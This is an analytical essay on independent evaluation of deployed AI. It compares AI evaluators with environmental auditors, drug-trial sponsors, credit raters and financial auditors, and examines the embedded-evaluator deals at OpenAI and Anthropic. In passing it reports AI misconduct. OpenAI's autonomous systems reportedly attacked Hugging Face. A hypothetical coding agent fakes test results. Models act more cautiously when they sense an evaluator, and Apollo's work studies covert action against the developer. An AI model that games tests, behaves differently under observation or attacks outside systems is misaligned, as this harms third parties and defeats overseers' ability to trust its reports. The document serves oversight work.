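Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that officials could not pick the auditor either. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment. But the rules also say an auditor's tasks include audits assigned by the company behind a project, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. They leave the payment of audit fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that a central or pooled fund should pay auditors. The Gujarat experiment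 supports using such a fund as part of a package of reforms, but it cannot show what would happen if India adopted random assignment without one.

### Drug and device companies that fund their own trials

Medical research offers much more evidence, though most of it is not experimental. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared studies funded by drug and device manufacturers with studies funded by others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

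The review reports risk ratios, which here are the share of industry-funded studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Reached a favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
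| Reported favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64% of industry-funded studies would find the same. The evidence on harms is too weak to support a conclusion in either direction.

The industry-funded studies were no worse on most standard checks for bias, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, and they did better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But a sponsor can follow these procedures and still influence the result. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways to do this, including through how the sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data and chooses which results to report.

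A company could compare its new painkiller with too low a dose of an older one. Even if it assigned patients at random, blinded everyone involved and reported every number correctly, the new drug would look better than it should. An AI developer gains a similar advantage by tuning the test instructions only for its own model.

Some of the gap may exist because companies pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising, which would make their trials succeed more often even without bias. But the review also found that conclusions matched results less often in industry-funded studies (risk ratio 0.83), which companies' skill at picking good drugs cannot easily explain.

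Mixed funding may reduce bias towards the sponsor, although the evidence is only a correlation. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded entirely by industry and 80% of trials funded by both industry and others.

Industry-funded studies do not always find larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal experiments on statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, and found larger effects in the studies without industry funding. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others, a difference that could be due to chance.

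### Credit ratings paid for by borrowers

Credit rating agencies grade companies and bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for these ratings, but now the bond issuers usually do. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974, when its competitor Moody's was already doing so. Before the switch, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds, and afterwards the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain, on bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality.

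Higher ratings can still be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became better at predicting defaults relative to those of investor-paid agencies. Issuers might share more information with an agency they are paying. The new ratings could have reflected both better information and some favouritism.

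More recent evidence comes from loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. The rate on a 2005 credit line for the Walt Disney Company would not change if S&P lowered Disney's rating from A+ to A, but a further cut to A− would cost Disney up to $225,000 more a year. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) used such differences to test whether agencies avoid downgrades that would cost their clients money.

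They found that when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points less likely, a reduction of 26% from the average. The effect also appeared when they compared the same loan at different times, so it did not come only from stronger companies choosing such loans. It also persisted during a crash in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly have hidden their troubles from the agencies.

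S&P and Moody's later reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage investments, and both renewed their commitment to rating quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements weakened the pattern in these loans.

They also found that banks charged more for loans where the agencies' conflict of interest was larger, which suggests that the banks knew about it. Investors who later bought the loans did not adjust for it as much. Well-informed readers can partly correct for a biased measurement, but the people who depend on it most may not know they need to.

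Having investors pay for credit ratings, instead of the issuers being rated, would not necessarily make the ratings more reliable. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's, which issuers pay, was slower to spot default risk than Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. But *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones and found that neither business model was reliably better. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

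Investors also have their own interests, and may prefer a credit rating that suits their existing investments to an accurate one (*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

### Financial auditing after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also selling Enron other services. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, so a strict audit could have put both fees at risk. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

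Regulators were already worried about such arrangements. The *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, issued by the US financial markets regulator, the SEC, took effect in February 2001, ten months before Enron collapsed. But its new limits on valuation and internal audit work did not apply to audit firms until August 2002.

Congress went further in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed three things about the audits of public companies:

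- **What auditors can sell.** The U.S. Code's *Audit requirements* now forbid an audit firm to provide certain other services to a company while auditing it. They include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets, internal auditing, management work and legal services. An auditor who did these jobs could end up checking the firm's own work or acting on the client's behalf. Auditors can still sell some services, such as tax advice, with approval from the client's audit committee.
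- **Who appoints them.** According to the Center for Audit Quality (2021), which represents audit firms, the audit committee rather than management must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. The committee consists of board members who are independent of management.
- **Who inspects them.** A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects audit firms and can discipline them. EY (2017), itself a large audit firm, says this ended more than a century in which the profession regulated itself.

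These rules left part of the old conflict in place, because the company still pays for its own audit. The Act requires the partner leading an audit to step down after five years, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change audit firms, but Congress did not mandate it.

According to *Auditor Independence* (2024), the SEC alleged in 2019 that PwC had provided prohibited services in 19 engagements for 15 public companies. The case shows that a ban needs enforcement and that the regulator could detect possible violations. It is much harder to say how far the Act improved audits, because Congress applied its independence rules to public companies generally instead of keeping a random half under the old rules, as in Gujarat.

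### Meta's studies of the 2020 election

Meta's research on the 2020 US election is closer to measuring deployed AI, because the researchers studied a live product using data that only the company held. Meta, then called Facebook, worked with outside academics to test how Facebook and Instagram affected users' political views and behaviour. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose its 15 other members.

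The project had unusually strong safeguards. Facebook (2020) promised that the researchers would record their plans and hypotheses in advance, publish their findings in open-access journals, and seek participants' explicit consent. It also planned to share data with identifying details removed, so that others could check the results. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) adds that the company did not pay the outside researchers. They had the final say over their papers' conclusions.

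Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who observed the project, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not consider the project a model for future collaborations. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he discussed his description of the arrangement as "independence by permission". The academics could work independently because Meta allowed it, and Meta could presumably refuse next time.

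Meta influenced the 2020 US election studies mostly before there were any results to report. It helped shape the research questions and methods, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. It also held all the data and provided only certain kinds, as Wagner notes in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*.

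The order of the papers may also have mattered. Wagner says in *Does social media polarize voters?*, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, that Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Even if every paper were accurate, the public would hear the most reassuring results first.

The first papers found that changing people's feeds did not reduce polarisation. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Some of the academics disagreed with this interpretation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. An experiment that changes some users' feeds for a few months cannot show how the platform has affected a whole country over many years.

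One experiment compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. In 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in a letter to *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to the ranking algorithm around the election, while the experiment was running. The changes reduced the spread of unreliable news, so the ranked feed in the experiment may have looked better than the one people normally used.

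Meta had publicly announced temporary emergency measures against election misinformation in November 2020. The experiment's random assignment allowed a fair comparison of the two feeds as they worked during those months, but the results may not apply to the feed before or after the emergency changes. AI developers update their products often, so an outside study of an assistant could easily have the same problem. The developer could reduce this problem by giving researchers a dated list of every change made during the study and letting them publish it.

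### Measurements without settled standards

In Gujarat, the people doing backchecks measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same methods, and could then compare the readings with a legal limit. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting standards, though they often must use judgement, such as when estimating an unusual asset's value.

Much AI measurement has no agreed standard for checking scores. Suppose a developer's evaluator scores a model at 95% for political even-handedness and a second evaluator scores it at 80%. The first evaluator might have been lenient, or the two might define even-handedness differently. If the definitions differ, a bonus for matching the second score would reward the first evaluator for adopting the second's definition, which may not be the better one. Measures of how productive an assistant makes people have the same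 problem.

Some AI measurements are easier to check. An outsider could rerun a fixed test on the same version of a model with the same settings, recalculate Microsoft's assisted hours from the original logs, or phone a random sample of people whose problems a customer service agent had supposedly resolved. Rerunning a test requires developers to publish or share their settings, which Reuel and colleagues found they seldom do.

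Checks like these can show whether a developer followed its own procedure and reported the result correctly, but not whether the procedure was a good one. Recalculating assisted hours, for example, would confirm the total but wouldn't test whether each prompt should count for six minutes.

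## What makes an outside AI evaluator independent

An outside evaluator who reruns a developer's tests or recalculates its figures may also have reasons to prefer one result. Even an evaluator who takes no money from the developer may need its permission to access a model, have donors or friends who work there, or be a candidate for a future job there.

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing and model access. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep working over time. In the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the resources those tests relied on were at most partly independent.

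### Parts that readers can check

If an evaluator publishes its terms, readers can check each of its ties to the developer. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published unusually full terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026). It will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* covers its funding.

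| What to check | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | OpenAI agreed to the pilot and must approve each embedded staff member |
| Who pays for the work | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who else funds the evaluator | In 2025, OpenAI employees gave 6% of its revenue and Anthropic employees gave 32% |
| Access | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, plus selected tests and records |
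| Time | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Publication | Transluce writes the report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on models it uses only internally |
| Staff | OpenAI can screen them for conflicts of interest |
| Hope of returning | Both sides intend a larger study in early 2027, with details still open |

Payment is the least worrying issue here, although people usually ask about it first. OpenAI's control over access matters more, because OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request. Transluce will at least publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The timing is also awkward. The six weeks end in January, so Transluce will probably be writing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with the company about the next one.

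The donations to Transluce from Anthropic employees are harder to judge. They came from individuals, with no restrictions on their use, and an employee who gives money to an evaluator may well want it to be tough. But if a damaging report lowers the value of Anthropic shares, donors who hold them have less to give, and Transluce would struggle to replace a third of its income.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

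Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. On September 18, 2026, the network published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed it, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. The signatories want every developer of the most advanced AI to accept such evaluators on at least these conditions:

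1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. The developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and offers no payment that depends on their findings.
2. **Variety.** Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where their conclusions differ.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms. The developer can remove only certain kinds of sensitive information, through a process with a time limit, and evaluators can speak directly to its board.
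4. **Protection.** Developers do not retaliate for unflattering findings, for example by suing, and evaluators can count on staying funded after reaching them.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the developer's own senior risk staff see, apart from customers' sensitive data, and can speak to employees one to one.

The Forum had already published a broader standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, with a checklist for any outside evaluation of an AI system. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least open-ended use of the model and ideally a view of its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and the freedom to choose the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

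The letter's rule on payment leaves a large gap. A developer could supply an evaluator's entire income, as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. The evaluator might still favor the developer in the hope of being hired again. In the Gujarat experiment, factories could not choose their auditors, and a central pool paid the auditors, but the letter requires neither arrangement.

### Bak-Coleman's critique and the Forum's answer

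The best-known attack on the Forum's independence, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traced money and staff between AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve member organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a member organisation, previously worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropy that supports AI safety work.

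Bak-Coleman then applies a test from METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have materially less trust in the assessment. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies in place of AI companies. Many people probably would trust it less. But a map of connections cannot show whether the evaluators' reports are too lenient. Checking for leniency would take something like Gujarat's repeat measurements, done by people without the same ties.

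People involved in the Forum's work responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it and on December 3, 2026 published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, in which he objects to several of AEF-1's rules.

**Recent jobs and job offers.** The AEF-1 checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left OpenAI last month, or who has an unsigned job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the answer on the checklist was still "No".

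AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow Goodfire to do the evaluation. The investment alone does not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

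Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator that takes no money from Anthropic could therefore still depend on a donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares. Transluce's figures for donations from developers' employees show that disclosure is feasible, but they would not reveal a donor who invests in a developer but doesn't work there.

An evaluator may soften a report to keep its access to a developer's future models. Disclosure rules can't fix this, since nearly every evaluator of unreleased models has the same incentive. The letter's fourth condition protects funding and deters lawsuits, but a developer that lets an agreement expire arguably hasn't retaliated. A multi-year contract signed before the evaluator has any findings would help more.

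The Forum has a better case than this list suggests. AEF-1 contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, which could cover a job offer even though the checklist doesn't include one. For the METR case, Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR evidently told readers about the talks without being prompted. He contrasts AEF-1's 19 pages with medical journal editors' one-page conflict policy, but AEF-1 also covers access, computing and time, which a journal's conflict policy doesn't have to cover. The letter's signatories also describe their own list as incomplete.

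Still, the objection about recent jobs seems right and easy to meet by adding one question about the past four years and another about job talks, because people tend to answer what is on a checklist. The Forum's members also have a conflict of interest, since they help write the standard by which others judge them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done so far

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly committed to embedding outside evaluators, which he proposed as a way to verify that AI companies were slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". This followed news that OpenAI's autonomous AI systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that outside assessors protect it against self-confirmation, the tendency to find what one expects.

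Anthropic made its first announcement on September 18, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October, it added SecureBio and METR, which already had employee-like access, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Published terms |
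|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic pays |
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Employee-like access; METR publishes the results |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |
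| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid |

OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator might learn what staff worry about. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

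In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on AI news, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that OpenAI voluntarily picked credible partners for valuable investigations but has not kept Altman's promise. That verdict seems fair. The METR study could be especially useful because METR can follow up on whatever it finds in the training records, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed.

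It is too early to judge most of the results. Transluce's team was not due to start until early December, and Apollo's four months run into 2027. METR, an outside evaluator, published its assessment of research at Anthropic three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

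Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the hardest to reconcile with the open letter. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has also said that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture as a whole is too large to depend on one client, but Faculty, its specialist AI business, will lead the work and could come to rely on the income.

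Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI. If it earns much of that by installing Claude, the letter's bar on other significant business with the developer would rule it out. Anthropic presents the same experience as a strength, since Accenture knows how companies use AI. But that knowledge doesn't make Accenture independent, just as knowing Enron's business well didn't make Arthur Andersen an independent auditor.

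### The dispute over publishing findings

Developers and critics disagree most sharply about who decides what the public can read. Amodei proposed letting Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, objects that a company that starts by reserving such a right has "already lost the game". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

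Some right to redact is hard to avoid, since a full account of how an evaluator got past a safeguard would help attackers. But "proprietary" could cover almost anything inside an AI company. For example, when METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested the risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR's conclusions did not change, but the comparison was part of its account of how OpenAI had responded to a recommendation, so readers lost some evidence about whether OpenAI listens to its evaluators.

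According to statements that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo's terms also restrict publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or grudge, but it also lets OpenAI delay or block a true statement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing, but not what it was. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain its own limits as an essential part of the agreement.

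OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly give companies this time, because publishing a flaw too early helps attackers. The argument is much weaker for a finding that the company ignored its own safety rules.

Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may never see results for the models it has most reason to ask about. But OpenAI must let the complete report go to the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board. This is a real safeguard if the committee acts on the report.

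### A small field with many ties

Few people have the expertise to evaluate a developer's AI systems. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since nobody else can check that role's work. People with that experience have mostly worked for a developer, and a developer can usually pay them more to come back. A ban on former employees would therefore remove many of the evaluators most likely to find a fault. Bak-Coleman describes a less strict rule that American heart specialists use when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. AI evaluators could similarly let recent employees explain a developer's systems without deciding what the report concludes. OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators already cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off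 periods.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out individuals at METR and elsewhere for ties both to effective altruism and to the companies they would evaluate. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters see advanced AI as a threat to humanity. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and has said it takes no funding from leading AI developers. AI companies and safety officials also say that the research community has always been small.

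Friends and former colleagues at a developer might make an evaluator too lenient, while a belief that AI could destroy humanity might make the same evaluator too severe. These effects may not cancel out. The belief may affect what evaluators study more than how severely they judge it, leading to many studies of AI takeover and few of, say, unfair treatment of job applicants. Hiring evaluators with other backgrounds would address that imbalance better than excluding the current ones, and the letter's second condition supports this approach.

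A developer could also buy an evaluator. According to Mowshowitz, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A sale would have made Goodfire part of the company whose models it examines, and any rival that used Goodfire's tools would have had to trust OpenAI with what those tools revealed. Even without a sale, Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks more like contract work than an independent check, as Mowshowitz observes, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

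### One evaluation under three arrangements

A hypothetical case illustrates the trade-off between an evaluator's access to a developer's systems and its distance from the developer. A developer announces that its coding agent fakes results in only 1% of tasks. The figure comes from 500 tasks, and the developer does not mention that it dropped another 200 because they seemed unreliable. The agent fakes results on 8% of the dropped tasks.

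An evaluator with only public access opens an ordinary account, writes 1,000 tasks and finds 30 faked results, or 3%, with a margin of error of about 1 point. It can publish the next day without asking anyone. The developer replies that the tasks were unusual, and the evaluator cannot show otherwise because it has not seen the developer's tasks. But public access also lets anyone else test the system. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* points out that this brings in doctors, lawyers, journalists and people from many countries, who may notice problems that a specialist would miss.

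Suppose a developer pays an evaluator to rerun its test, supplies the 500 tasks and gives it three weeks before the launch. The evaluator does the work competently and gets 1% again. Its report is accurate but makes a misleading figure look more trustworthy. A better contract would let the evaluator ask how the developer chose the tasks, but the developer writes the contract and can leave that right out.

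An embedded evaluator notices the 200 missing tasks in the test's history and asks an engineer about them. It runs all 700 tasks and finds 21 faked results, or 3%, which also explains the public result. But the developer considers the dropped tasks confidential and redacts them. By then the evaluator has been having lunch with the engineer who dropped them for three months, and it would like to return next year. Edwards calls this kind of setup a "recipe for cultural capture".

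The chance that the public learns about the fault is the chance that the evaluator finds it, multiplied by the chance that it then publishes a clear account. With invented numbers:

| | Finds the fault | Publishes it clearly if found | Public learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| Paid contract | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Embedding | 80% | 50% | 40% |

On these numbers, embedding is worth the loss of distance from the developer. It would no longer be worth it if redactions, friendships and the hope of returning cut the middle figure from 50% to below about 24%. The terms of publication therefore matter as much as the access, although people have complained more loudly about access to Slack. Embedding can also help when nothing is published, because the developer may quietly restore the 200 tasks.

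A model may also behave differently when the evaluator works inside the company. Krywko reports that in August 2026 Transluce found that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they took the user for an employee of an AI lab. The effect was small on average, but an agent that recognised an embedded evaluator might fake fewer results. The evaluator could check for this by running some of the tasks through an ordinary customer account.

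Better technology may eventually reduce the need to choose. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which an evaluator and a model's owner could run a test together without showing each other their secret code. Software checks that the hidden parts cannot send anything out, and both sides approve the run and agree beforehand who gets the result. The pilot, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fell short of the full design. Even a perfect version would only protect the two sides' secrets during a test they had already agreed on, so an evaluator would still need to talk to the engineer to learn about the 200 missing tasks.

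## Who should control the measurement of deployed AI

Anthropic and OpenAI have announced outside evaluators who will study models, safeguards and safety tests, but the published subjects do not include user surveys, rating buttons or dashboards. So the developer still makes most of the decisions about how to measure what a product does for people once it is on sale. Customers, specialist verifiers or governments could make some of those decisions instead. The table shows how the five design decisions might look under each arrangement.

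| Decision | Developer alone | Developer with a published method and an outside check | Customer | Independent verification organisation | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to ask or test | Whatever suits the product team | The same, but announced in advance | Whatever matters to its own business | Requirements in a published standard | Questions set by law or regulation |
| Whom to include | Usually active users | A stated group that the checker can recount | Staff with and without licences | A sample that the verifier draws | Anyone it can legally reach |
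| When | Any time | On dates fixed in advance | Before renewal | As planned before testing | At regular intervals |
| How to score | Its own formula | Its own formula, which the checker recalculates | Its own wages and records | The verifier's method | An official method |
| What to publish | What it chooses | Every planned result | Usually nothing | A short public statement | Totals, unless it has grounds for secrecy |

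### The developer, alone or with a check

A developer that controls all measurement of its own AI can work quickly and without sharing users' conversations with another organisation. If it changes its assistant on Monday, it can compare ratings by Wednesday, when an outside body would still be negotiating for access. But nobody outside the developer can tell which results it left out. Its defenders can reply that the market will correct this, because customers who expected large savings and see none will stop paying. That argument is convincing when the benefits are easy to see, but less so when customers judge them from the developer's own dashboard.

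A developer could keep its logs but publish its questions, formulas and sampling rules before collecting any data, and have an outsider confirm that it followed them. This is probably the cheapest improvement. Its main weakness is that the formula may be bad even if the developer follows it exactly. But publication also lets customers and academics criticize the formula, as they already can with Microsoft's, and the developer could ask the outsider to comment on the method too.

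Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason not to publish this kind of method. Companies have good reasons to hide how they train their models, but a survey question is no longer secret once an employee reads it.

### The customer

A customer knows what its employees' time is worth and holds records that the developer lacks, such as complaints, overtime and work that had to be redone. It can also survey people who have no licence. Its biggest handicap is its dependence on the developer for much of the other data.

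*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a November 2026 paper by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, describes how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to extract data from its automated system. When the state's auditor general requested data, the agency failed to provide a complete and credible set on time, which hampered later audits. A customer can reduce this risk by signing a contract that entitles it to raw counts and survey answers in a usable format.

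The manager who bought the licences may also want a good result, so a large company could have its internal auditors measure the system instead. A firm with 30 employees has no internal auditors and too few users to learn much from a survey, but a trade association could run the same survey at 50 such firms and reach up to 1,500 people.

### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation, or verifier, could examine confidential information from both the developer and the customer without revealing either company's secrets to the other. Kalkar and colleagues propose several versions of each report. The company under assessment and the body that licenses the verifier would get the full version, customers would learn how the model performs in their own setting, and the public would get a statement of what the verifier examined, the overall result and its limitations.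 If a company withheld information, the verifier could report that it had too little evidence to judge, rather than giving the company a pass.

Few people have the skills to measure deployed AI. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that Illinois's new AI law describes a profession that does not exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that even skilled evaluators struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to.

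Kalkar and colleagues would license verifiers only for particular kinds of work, so expertise in classroom AI tutors would not by itself qualify someone to assess a model's hacking ability. They also suggest testing evaluators the way forensic laboratories test their staff, sometimes by hiding test cases among real ones. For survey work, a tester could plant a dataset that badly underrepresents light users and check whether evaluators notice.

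Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, which makes models harder to verify. Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding should apply only to the version tested, so a three-month evaluation could easily be out of date by the time it is published. Survey questions and dashboard formulas change much less often (Microsoft still uses factors from 2023), so an assessment of them would stay useful for longer.

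### Governments

A government can make every developer answer the same questions and does not need permission to study a product. But it may prefer certain answers. An administration campaigning against "woke AI" will have strong views on how to measure political bias, and a minister who has promised that AI will raise productivity may favor generous estimates of hours saved. Employees may also object to a state agency holding records of what they asked a chatbot.

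These objections are strongest if the government does the measuring itself. Kalkar and colleagues instead propose that lawmakers decide which systems need checking, a standards body decide what to check, and verifiers do the work. They add that the body licensing the verifiers might be better off outside government, away from political shifts and public-sector salary caps, like ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. A government that wants its own figures could collect only totals and fix the publication dates in advance, so that nobody could delay disappointing results.

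AI companies can influence public standards too. California's new law on verifiers requires the working groups that advise on its standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers will know things that officials do not. Competitors may monitor one another, but they also share an interest in standards that are easy to meet.

### Separating who pays from who evaluates

Developers profit from their products, so it seems fair that they, rather than taxpayers, pay for checking them. The difficulty is preventing developers from also choosing the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from a developer and has a 90% chance of next year's contract after a lenient report, but only 50% after a harsh one. A harsh report then costs it $400,000 in expected income. It would lose nothing if someone else assigned the work and ignored whether earlier reports were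 favourable.

Kalkar and colleagues compare several existing ways of paying for oversight, most of which solve only part of this problem.

| Model | Who pays | What limits the payer's influence | What remains weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK "skilled person" reviews of financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator can order the review and appoint the reviewer | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer |
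| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about removed posts | Meta, initially $130 million through an irrevocable trust | The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts | The board needs further money from Meta |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Separate committees oversee and review the research | Sponsors have to keep contributing |
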